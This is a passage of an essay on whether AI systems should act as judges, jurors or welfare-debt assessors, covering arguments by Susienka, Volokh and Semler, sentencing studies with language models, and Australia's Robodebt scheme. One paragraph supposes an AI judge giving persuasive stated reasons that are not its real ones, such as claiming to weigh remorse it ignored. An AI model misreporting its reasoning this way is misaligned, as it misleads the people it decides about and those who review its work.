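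Susienka expects critics to say that she has assumed AI systems are not agents. She grants that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they cannot take up responsibilities because they lack self-consciousness, emotion, a human body and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. She adds that even a machine that could bear moral weight would lack the relationships that give people duties to one another. This last argument is weaker for judges than for parents or friends. The judge has probably never met the burglar, and she owes him justice because the state appointed her. If a machine were a moral agent, the state could presumably appoint it too. Susienka would then have to rely on shared vulnerability, including the possibility that the judge could one day be a defendant herself. That possibility is even more important to the case for juries.

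Susienka's other argument is about the people who hand decisions over. The philosopher John Dewey thought democracy breaks down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka argues that people who leave their gravest decisions to machines will come to see themselves as having nothing to contribute, and will lose capacities that a dignified life requires. This resembles Semler's worry about Moral Shrinking but is more political. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A judge who has to send people to prison under a harsh law may come to think the law is wrong, but no official has that experience if a system applies the law.

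Some judges act on such doubts. In the interview *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if the law compels a decision that will set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she may add a footnote explaining why she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. A language model could write such a footnote too, so human judging protects a body of officials with reason to make such criticism more than it protects the criticism itself. That gives the public a reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't give the burglar a complaint of his own, because he can receive a good sentence even while judges in general lose touch with the law.

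Susienka accepts that automation may sometimes be the best option overall, for example when the alternative is a long delay. She also accepts that a defendant from a group that the courts have long mistreated might prefer an AI judge, and she would let him have one. She wants public debate to decide which cases carry a right to a human decision. This right works much like the pro tanto reason in the five-step argument, because she lets other considerations override it.

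### Judging one man by the record of others

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics. She doesn't want a court to judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, and she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case".

Eric Loomis made a similar objection in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison, referring to a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit more crimes. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) recounts Loomis's complaint that the score was based on statistics about other people's reoffending, not on data about him. The state supreme court rejected this, holding that the score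 merely gave the judge "more complete information".

The court limited what judges may do with a score. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but they must not use it to decide whether to imprison him or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. A judge will struggle to keep these questions apart, because an offender who cannot live safely in the community will usually go to prison. The court also required any report containing a score to warn the judge that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not individual high-risk offenders. It therefore accepted much of Loomis's argument about statistics, but not his conclusion that judges should ignore the scores.

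Taken literally, Susienka's claim about probability is false. If 70 out of 100 offenders with one kind of record commit another crime within two years, and only 10 out of 100 with another kind do, a parole board would be foolish to ignore the difference. The board can't tell from these figures whether a particular man is one of the 70, but it can't reliably tell by human judgment either. A judge who expects the burglar to settle down once the baby arrives is relying on what she has seen other young fathers do. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) makes the same point about witnesses. People distrust the testimony of a litigant's close friend because they know from experience that friends in general are biased.

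A judge can, however, let the burglar show that he is an exception. If his employer writes that he has kept the same job for three years and can have it back, the judge can consider the letter. COMPAS couldn't use a letter like that, but a language model can, so this limitation applies to older risk scores and not to all machines.

The more defensible part of Susienka's objection is that the burglar deserves a sentence that matches what he did. Adding three months because men from his neighbourhood often reoffend would punish him for other men's crimes. This objection applies to any punishment based on predictions, whether a program or a judge makes them.

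Susienka also objects that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones, and more often underestimated the danger posed by white defendants. The company that owns COMPAS disputes many of the criticisms, and whether the program is unfair depends largely on how one defines fairness. A better program might remove this objection, but there would still be no one to bear the moral weight of the burglar's sentence.

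### Wise judgments without wise judges

Volokh thinks nobody has to bear it. He proposes testing an AI judge against, say, ten average human judges. They would all write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts would evaluate the opinions without knowing who wrote which. He would consider the program good enough to be a judge if it did at least as well as the average human. Volokh compares this to promotion in a law firm, where the partners check a junior lawyer's drafts for some years, then stop checking and make her a partner.

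Each expert on the panel judges an opinion by whether it persuaded her that the result was right. In a draft of the article, Volokh includes the question of what sentence is proper in the circumstances. He prefers persuasion to correctness as the criterion because people disagree about what is fair or wise, and there is no answer key to settle the disagreement. In an ordinary trial, too, the side that persuades the judge wins.

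Volokh expects many people to object that judges should be wise, compassionate and merciful, and that machines cannot be. He replies that courts need wise and compassionate *judgments*, not wise and compassionate judges, and that the panel can look for compassion in the opinions if it wants to. He values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficient results. On this view, taking moral responsibility for a sentence matters only if it leads to better sentences.

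Volokh admits that this is a form of utilitarianism, at least about how to choose judges. He adds that even followers of Kant could use his test, by picking the judge whose results they thought morally right. But a follower of Kant may also care about how the judge treats the defendant, and a panel cannot see this by reading opinions. The panel assesses the burglar's sentence as legal writing, though it is also something a court is doing to him. The draft mentions the belief that human dignity requires a hearing before fellow humans, but only as one reason why the public might be hostile to AI judges. Volokh suggests that such hostility may fade, as opposition to in vitro fertilisation did in the 1970s. If the belief is true, though, denying someone a human hearing would still be wrong after the public stopped objecting.

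Volokh's test also has a problem with sincerity. He accepts that an AI judge's stated reasons might not be the real ones, since the program would choose whichever result it could defend most persuasively. He thinks human judges are similar, because they often can't tell why they reached a decision and then offer reasons they hope will persuade. A burglar might therefore read in the sentencing opinion that the court took account of his remorse when it had made no difference. The opinion would describe practical consideration that he never received. A human judge could mislead him in the same way, but then he would have a complaint against her.

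"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, was an early study of public attitudes to AI judges. In two experiments, people thought legal proceedings less fair when an AI system decided the case than when a human did. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision in a way they could understand. The gap also seemed to come mainly from a belief that humans would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. These findings date from before most people had used a chatbot, so they may be a poor guide to attitudes now. They support Volokh's view more than Susienka's, because they suggest that people cared more about getting a careful and correct decision than about having a human make it. But public opinion can't settle whether the burglar has a claim to a human judge, or whether his sentence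 is just.

### The double standard

Critics can accuse Susienka of a double standard for comparing AI systems with an attentive judge who weighs every fact about the burglar's life, when many real judges are nothing like that. Solove and Matsumi reject the wider claim that machines decide better than flawed humans, which they call the "Awful Human Argument", but there is fairly strong evidence that humans decide badly.

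In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported giving 50 American federal judges identical files and asking each to pass sentence. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. More recently, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile-court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study of parole hearings, in which the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during each session and recovered after the judges had eaten. Critics pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order and prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so hunger may explain less of the pattern than it seems to.

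AI systems can sentence much more consistently than human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study therefore suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than humans.

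The finding about consistency is stronger than the one about accuracy. The study measures accuracy against the judges' average, with the stated caveat that nobody knows the correct sentence. But a program that printed the average sentence for rape would score perfectly on the rape case without reading the file, and if judges as a group were too harsh, the program's sentences would be too. With only two cases, the study also can't show how well the models respond to differences between offenders, as practical consideration requires.

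Models are not consistent at everything. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to very different conclusions about what a legal text meant. This objection is weaker than it was, because newer models may be steadier and a court could require everyone to use the same wording.

Semler replies to the charge of a double standard by distinguishing imperfection from incapacity. A tired judge who ignores the burglar's remorse has failed to do something she can do, while a system that is not a moral agent cannot do it at all. This difference justifies treating them differently. The burglar can complain that the judge should have listened, and reformers can ask the court to give her fewer cases or more breaks.

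Semler is right that these are different kinds of failure, but that doesn't make the system's failure worse for the burglar. A capacity that the judge never used does little for him, just as the car loan applicant gains nothing from an officer who only reads off her credit score. If he risks three years before one judge and twenty before another, he might gladly give up the chance of consideration for a reliable sentence, because a difference of seventeen years in prison would outweigh most reasons for preferring a human.

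But courts have other ways to reduce that risk. Sentencing guidelines narrow the range from which judges choose. A court could also use software to flag unusually harsh or lenient sentences, and ask the judge to explain them before passing them. If such measures achieve most of the consistency of an AI judge while leaving the decision to a person, replacing the judge may add too little consistency to outweigh Susienka's reason against it. The double-standard objection is therefore strongest in courts that have tried such measures without success or cannot afford them.

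### The war crimes appeal

An experiment with real judges offers a closer look at how they differ from an AI system. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges (later papers count 31) 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal, slightly altered, from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had appealed against his conviction for war crimes, and the judges had to uphold or overturn it. The materials included the facts, summaries of the statute and the lower court's judgment, and invented briefs that focused on one easily understandable question of law.

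Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. An earlier decision, or *precedent*, supported the conviction in two versions and went against it in the other two. In each pair, legally irrelevant details made the defendant sympathetic in one version and unsympathetic in the other. Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would. Spamann and Klöhn found that the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

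The same case produced the opposite result with students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. It followed the precedent over 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the students, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Trying to make the model decide more like a human judge, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, the model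 would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

The model's training is a more likely cause of this than its architecture, the explanation given in the summary. In a 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI systems learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. The judges in the original experiment left sympathy out of their written reasons. A model trained on thousands of opinions like theirs would learn that sympathy plays no part in judging.

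Posner and his collaborators have since tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a different case. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given this case to 61 federal judges in an experiment reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. The judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident and had to work out which state's law applied. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

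This follow-up strengthens the evidence that models apply legal rules well. It shows little about mercy, because Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy influenced the human judges either. Their study included about twice as many judges as the war crimes experiment, so their result is a reason not to conclude from that experiment that sympathy generally sways judges. A model's indifference to sympathy can also vary. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) assigned language models the profiles of different jurors and found that the models' decisions could depend on ideology or on affinity with the defendant.

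### Sympathy as reason or mistake

The columnist Jason Willick, whom Norton and Rapoport quote, wrote that the war crimes experiment shows either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or their "superior wisdom", and that these may be the same thing. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, arguing that human judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad moral or social results. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

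The comparison with students doesn't establish this. Students may be worse judges than professionals because they have never run a trial or don't know how a ruling will work in practice, but they could still be right to ignore whether a man accused of war crimes is likeable. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie point out in *Heart Versus Head* (2015) that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants. Volokh likewise says that AI judges could help to avoid human prejudices, including favouring people with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories.

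Whether a judge is wrong to be influenced by sympathy depends on the question before the court. In this appeal, the question was whether the conviction was lawful, and being pleasant does not make a defendant less guilty. The experimenters varied only how sympathetic the defendant seemed, not how unjust it would be to uphold the conviction. The judges who were influenced by sympathy were therefore probably making a mistake. They did not mention it in their written reasons, which is some evidence that they were unaware of its influence or could not defend it.

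The question at sentencing is different, and similar facts can be good reasons there. The burglar's remorse may affect how much blame he deserves, and a prison term may be harder on him and his family because of the baby. Sympathy can lead a judge to notice these facts and ask about them. Aristotle's equitable judge also departs from the letter of the law, but because lawmakers did not foresee the case, not because he has taken a liking to someone. One test of whether a sympathetic judge is reasoning morally is whether she would be willing to state her reason in open court and apply it to the next defendant. She could say that she shortened the burglar's sentence because he returned the laptop and apologised, but hardly that she did so because he reminded her of her son.

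*Judge AI* is also weaker evidence against AI sentencing than it looks. GPT-4o ignored sympathy because the law made it irrelevant to the appeal. Sentencing law often requires judges to consider remorse and hardship, so a system that followed the law strictly would have to count them. It might do so more evenly than a judge who warms to some defendants and not others. Susienka's objection to using such a system would remain, but it would be about whether anyone had treated remorse and hardship as reasons, not whether they had changed the sentence.

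### What courts tell judges about AI

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that human judges will be around for a while but that AI will significantly affect their work, especially in trial courts. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that a majority of American federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity. Many of these uses don't involve making the decision itself. Norton and Rapoport mention summarising transcripts, drawing up timelines and getting background on an unfamiliar area of law.

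Official guidance mostly tries to keep judicial decisions with human judges. In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts cautioned judges in interim guidance against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, gave some of the reasons in its 2025 guidelines for American judges. As Norton summarises them, AI output may be inaccurate, a judge may rely on information that the parties have had no chance to answer, and relying too much on AI may undermine the human judgment central to judicial decisions. In England and Wales, guidance that the judiciary first issued in 2023 makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

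Personal responsibility ensures that somebody will answer for the burglar's sentence. Posner wants at least that, even when a case could go either way: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ...". But a judge who copied nine months from a chatbot and signed the order would also be responsible for the sentence, as would a judge who flipped a coin. The American warning against delegation is closer to what Susienka asks for, because it concerns who makes the decision as well as who takes the blame. It leaves open how much thought a judge must give to the burglar before a sentence drafted by a system becomes her own.

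## Deciding guilt as a juror

A man shouts at a roofer outside a pub and steps towards him. The roofer punches him and breaks his jaw, and later says he thought the man was about to attack. At the trial, in England, the jury has to decide whether the roofer really thought so and, if he did, whether the force he used was reasonable. What counts as reasonable is partly a moral question, and the law leaves it to twelve members of the public who have no legal training and never have to explain their verdict.

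If today's AI systems are not moral agents, the five-step argument gives the roofer a reason to object to one of them deciding his case, but not to an artificial juror that *is* a moral agent. Semler thinks he would have a reason to object to that juror too. To show why, she imagines an artificial agent that reasons about morality as well as any person and acts on its conclusions because they are right, but has no experiences at all.

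### Indifference between agents

Anyone who thinks a decision-maker only needs to be a moral agent will accept what Semler calls Indifference, the principle that whenever somebody has to make a moral decision, "we should be indifferent between a human moral agent and an artificial moral agent". To motivate it, she imagines two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and at the moral decisions that come with it. A hospital has no reason to prefer one to the other. If it would hire either of them but turns away an artificial doctor who is just as good, it seems to be favouring humans merely because they are human, which looks like a prejudice known as *speciesism*.

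In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) words the principle differently, as the claim that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one. People who reject this version aren't favouring their own species, because they would accept an alien who could feel pain and guilt. But a preference for conscious agents could also be a prejudice. An airline has good reason to require its pilots to see well, while a call centre with the same requirement would be excluding people without good reason. So Semler needs to show that jurors need feelings to do their job, as pilots need eyesight.

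### The mechanic and the commander

Semler starts with two easier cases, a mechanic whose customer has a sick cat and a commander who may send a soldier, Eleanor, to her death. She would accept an artificial mechanic but not an artificial commander. She concedes that talking to the mechanic might be the customer's only conversation that day, but doesn't think this is enough to require a human mechanic.

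An artificial commander would consider everything a human one would. But soldiers need to trust one another and feel that they are in it together, and Semler expects a commander to feel the weight of the decision and live with it afterwards. If an artificial commander recklessly sent a soldier into battle without support, reprogramming it to do better next time would not be enough.

Semler therefore replaces Indifference with the weaker principle that we should be indifferent between the two kinds of agent only when moral agency is all that matters.

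The two cases differ in their stakes as well as in the relationship, since a place in a queue matters much less than Eleanor's life. Suppose the mechanic is deciding which of two ambulances to repair first, and a patient may die because the other is delayed. The stakes are now as high as the commander's, but the mechanic has no bond with the patients. People who would still accept an artificial mechanic here agree with Semler that the relationship makes the difference, while those who wouldn't may be reacting to the stakes.

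### Two asymmetries

According to Semler, an artificial moral agent without consciousness would differ from a human in two ways that matter morally. One, the *moral status asymmetry*, is that human moral agents are also moral patients and the artificial agent is not. This assumes, as many philosophers believe, that only a conscious being can be a moral patient. The artificial agent could then wrong people even though nobody could wrong it. It would have to sacrifice itself to protect a human from even a minor rights violation, unless other people's interests were at stake. Its owners could destroy it for a mistake, or punish it for something it hadn't done, without wronging it.

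The *affective asymmetry* is that humans feel emotions, while the artificial agent has at most the thoughts and behaviour that go with them. If you broke a promise to it, it could conclude that you were unreliable and avoid you, but it would not be hurt. It could work out that the roofer was frightened without feeling afraid for him.

Semler thinks these asymmetries limit the relationships people can have with such an agent. Adults and children can have real relationships despite their unequal duties, but the inequality changes the kind of relationship. A parent may confiscate a child's phone, for example, but not vice versa. Friendship and romance also require each side to feel something for the other. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, Ernie is mistaken about their relationship, however well Bert behaves. Some users of the chatbot Replika say they love it while knowing that it feels nothing.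 Semler accepts that their feelings are sincere but compares the relationship to a fan's attachment to a celebrity.

The asymmetries also affect responsibility. An artificial moral agent could *be* responsible for what it did, because it would understand its reasons and control its actions. But *holding* someone responsible often involves wanting them to feel guilty, and sometimes wanting them to suffer. John Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people want to punish a robot in this way but the robot is not a fit target. Semler concludes that we have reason to prefer a human for any decision that depends on a relationship requiring feeling or equal status, or on a form of responsibility requiring feeling.

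Semler concludes that we should always prefer human jurors. A defendant is supposed to face a jury of peers. Artificial jurors would be peers in one sense, because they could recognise and act on moral reasons as the defendant can, but they would not be the defendant's equals as beings who can suffer wrongs. Convicting someone is also a way of blaming them, and Semler thinks agents without feelings cannot fully take part in that. She presents this as a reason to prefer human jurors and leaves open whether it supports a right to a human decision.

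### Whether jurors need feelings

Courts try to keep feelings out of the jury room. They remove jurors who know the defendant or the victim, and judges tell the rest to set sympathy aside, which an artificial juror would do perfectly. Semler agrees that feelings can cloud a juror's judgment, but argues that jurors still need the *capacity* for a genuine relationship with the defendant, because people who make such serious decisions about him should be his equals in the moral community.

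This answer relies on equality much more than on warmth. Eleanor's commander has trained her and shares the unit's dangers, but a juror that close to the roofer would have to leave the jury. We can therefore infer little about jurors from the commander, and Semler needs a reason to think that strangers who judge each other must be able to feel.

Blame might give us a reason to require a human juror, but companies seem to show that something without feelings can be held responsible. Courts convict and fine companies, and many philosophers think a company can be morally responsible in its own right. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can even do what we want feelings of guilt to make people do, which is to accept that they were at fault, compensate the victims, and change whatever led to the harm. Semler grants this, but says that when a company spills oil into the sea, we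 also want somebody to feel terrible about it.

She is probably right about what people want from an oil company. Jurors are in a different position because they do the blaming, at least until it turns out that they have convicted an innocent man. He may then want them to feel terrible, but the law doesn't hold them responsible for the mistake. English judges have been unable to punish jurors for their verdicts since 1670, when a court freed a juror whom a judge had imprisoned for helping to acquit the Quakers William Penn and William Mead. An army can put a reckless commander on trial, so the commander's capacity for guilt has a place in a formal practice, but there is no equivalent practice for jurors.

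A jury, like a company, is arguably a group agent with no consciousness of its own. Semler replies that a jury contains conscious people who can each regret their part in a bad verdict. The same is true of a company, but an artificial agent need not contain anyone who feels anything.

Human jurors sometimes feel nothing, too. Severe depression can leave a woman numb for weeks. If she sits through the roofer's trial in that state, follows the evidence and reaches the right verdict for the right reasons, she doesn't seem to have wronged him. Semler could reply that she still has the capacity to feel. But a simpler difference between her and an artificial juror is that the state could put her on trial too, and she would suffer if it sent her to prison.

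### Jurors who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base an argument on this difference. A judgment has *role-reversibility* if the person judging could also be in the position of the person judged. A juror who decides that the roofer's punch was unreasonable applies a standard that another jury may apply to her if she gets into a fight. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule.

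Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility matters in a democracy because of self-rule. A wise foreign governor might give a country better laws than its people would have chosen, but the people would not be governing themselves. Similarly, if the roofer's judges could never be subject to the law they applied to him, they would be ruling him from outside, even if they ruled well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury as the clearest example of role-reversibility. They don't claim that juries came about for this reason, but they think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping juries.

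Role-reversibility requires only that judges could stand trial, though most never will. In 2011 a federal court sentenced Mark Ciavarella, a former Pennsylvania judge, to 28 years in prison for corruption connected with the private detention centres to which he had sent children. A king whom no court could try would fail this requirement, however fair his judgments were, and so would a machine that could not be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants.

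It is less clear how real the possibility of a reversal has to be. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld Gwendolyn Hoyt's conviction for murdering her husband. Her jury was all male, because Florida called women for jury service only if they had volunteered. Those men could be charged with murder just as she could, but many people would say that they weren't her peers. If they weren't, then either role-reversibility requires more than being subject to the same law, or a jury of peers requires more than role-reversibility.

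A company can be a defendant. In 2002 a Houston jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. But nobody thinks this qualifies a company to be a juror. Putting robots on trial would not be enough to justify robot jurors either, if the robots had no more to fear from a conviction than a firm does. It seems to matter that a conviction could hurt the juror in much the way it would hurt the roofer. The juror therefore needs feelings so that she has something to lose, even if she keeps them out of her verdict.

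*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges may achieve those ends without it. One such end is presumably to stop powerful people from imposing on others what they would never accept themselves. A judge who can't go to prison may be careless about sending other people there. If a machine had no interests of its own to favour and reliably gave due weight to the roofer's interests, role-reversibility might be unnecessary as a safeguard.

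This objection is good against treating role-reversibility as a safeguard, but weaker against the argument from self-rule. If self-rule is valuable in itself, a machine cannot provide it by producing the results that self-ruling people would have wanted. The dispute resembles the one about the foreign governor, and people who only want to be governed well will side with Ebrahimi Afrouzi.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that using automated systems to avoid the need for discretion in government can reduce domination and hierarchy, and so help to create a society of free and equal people. A defendant might agree, since a verdict can depend on the jurors' mood. But Semler's artificial juror would still use discretion, because it would have to form its own view of what force was reasonable, just as a person would. Sparks and Jayaram's argument therefore supports fixed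 and predictable rules better than it supports artificial moral agents, and nobody has managed to write a fixed rule for how much force a frightened man may use.

### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. They would therefore keep some judgments human even if machines produced better results by every measure. In a February 2026 lecture, summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which gives people what they deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. The summary says that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, which is a weaker claim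 than the 2023 paper's claim that automating mercy is impossible.

The weaker claim is easier to defend. If rules can't explain mercy, a machine that only follows rules can't show it, but Semler's artificial juror wouldn't be limited to following rules. To exclude that juror too, one would have to say that real mercy comes only from somebody who might need it. That fits much of what people value in mercy, but it nearly makes the conclusion true by definition.

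Jurors can be merciful, because they can acquit a defendant they believe is guilty and the prosecution generally cannot appeal. But they don't give mercy evenly. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit the two white men who had murdered Emmett Till, a black boy of fourteen. The jurors may well have been able to imagine themselves as defendants, but they either failed to imagine themselves in Till's place or didn't care about it. Role-reversibility between juror and defendant does nothing by itself to protect the victim. In a town like that, an artificial juror who cared equally about everyone might have been the only fair one.

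### If artificial jurors could feel

Semler stipulates that the artificial agent feels nothing, but a real court might not be able to tell whether an AI juror feels anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) treats questions about AI consciousness as intractable, and points out that if we are unsure whether an AI is conscious, we are also unsure whether it is a moral patient. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that the public may be divided too, because some people may bond with AI systems and come to think them conscious, while others find the idea absurd. A verdict would carry little authority if half the country thought the jurors were machines that feel nothing.

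Artificial jurors might be moral patients even if they were not conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several theories that allow this, including some on which a being's welfare depends on whether it gets what it desires, and argues that it is hard to rule them all out. Semler acknowledges such views, and adds that followers of Kant may hold that every moral agent must also be a moral patient. If any of these views is right, the moral status asymmetry may disappear, but the affective asymmetry would remain. If the jurors could feel, both asymmetries would disappear, along with most of Semler's case against artificial jurors. Such jurors could also meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition if the state could put them on trial.

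But the state would then have to ask whether it was wronging its own jurors. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) discuss the common worry that robots will lack capacities that moral decisions require, such as empathy. They think this worry fades if robots become robustly intelligent, but that a new one replaces it, because people would be creating agents to do their bidding and those agents might have moral standing. They conclude that people will face serious difficulties in programming such agents to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the agents are conscious.

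Semler stipulates that her artificial agent reasons as well as a person, which removes the worry about its competence as a juror. The worry about its doing our bidding is harder to remove. The state compels human jurors to serve, but it doesn't create them for the purpose, and they go home when the trial is over. A conscious artificial juror might exist only to hear assault cases, and its makers could retrain it if they disliked its verdicts. Retraining it for that reason would wrong the juror if it had moral standing, and would threaten the roofer's chance of an independent jury either way.

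*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) proposes that developers avoid mistreating such beings by building AI that might be conscious only if it would have no good or bad experiences even if it were. Jurors built on this principle could serve without anyone worrying that they were suffering. But they also couldn't feel guilty about a wrongful conviction or suffer in prison, so anyone persuaded by Semler or by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would consider them unfit to judge the roofer.

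## Reclaiming welfare payments

A welfare agency trying to recover overpayments may have to deal with hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a jury can spend a week on one defendant. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government gave much of this work to a computer system, in a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. The scheme was unlawful, and it demanded money from many people who owed nothing. But humans designed it, and staff ran an early version by hand, so it is a less clear argument for letting humans decide than it first appears.

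### How the scheme produced debts

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, and higher earnings reduce that fortnight's benefit. Employers separately report to the tax office what they have paid their workers. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. It used to pick out about 20,000 suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would read each file, contact the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, ask the employer for detailed pay records.

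A royal commission investigated what replaced these reviews and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. The system sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. This is called *income averaging*. The system then calculated the benefit due on the average income and demanded back anything paid above that, with a 10% penalty.

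Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, declaring her income correctly throughout. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, so the system treats her as earning $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. An income of $500 would then reduce her benefit by $200 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, the system calculates a debt of $2,600, which the penalty raises to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

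Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the government's data for the commission and found that almost nobody who had earnings while on benefit earned the same amount all year (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). In Austaxpolicy, he adds that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

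People could correct the figures in theory, but the department made this hard. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The debt notices didn't explain how the debts had been calculated. By late January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with online.

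The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A class action led to about $112 million in further payments in 2022. The lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024. The Federal Court approved a new one, worth another $475 million, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the lawyers expected to start paying people before the end of 2026.

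### False debts and real hardship

The warehouse worker's debt came from a failure of epistemic consideration, because nobody found out what she had earned in each fortnight. A better system could have prevented the debt without being a moral agent. Australian employers now send the tax office their pay data every payday, so a program could compare that data with the earnings she reported each fortnight and confirm that she had reported them correctly.

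Now suppose she really was overpaid. She misread a form four years ago, and Centrelink gave her $2,600 too much. She has long since spent the money, and now lives on a carer's benefit while looking after a seriously ill son. An accurate system would send her a correct demand. Practical consideration would mean treating her situation as a reason to ask for the money in small instalments, to wait, or not to ask at all. If nobody does this, she has a complaint that better data could not resolve.

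The commission thought the scheme also treated people who did owe money unreasonably. They faced sudden demands for benefits they might have spent years before, and they couldn't get clear information about what they owed or why. The commission doubted that many of the debts were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives, and noted that nobody knows how many debts cost more to recover than they were worth.

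Most of the scandal was a failure of evidence. If the department had used exact pay records, it would have had no basis for most of the demands it sent to people like the warehouse worker, and there would have been no legal case against averaging. It would still have treated people harshly, but fewer of them. The refunds don't show how much of the scandal came from each failure, because the government refunded or cancelled debts based on averaging whether or not the person owed something. The $1.751 billion is therefore not a measure of false debt alone.

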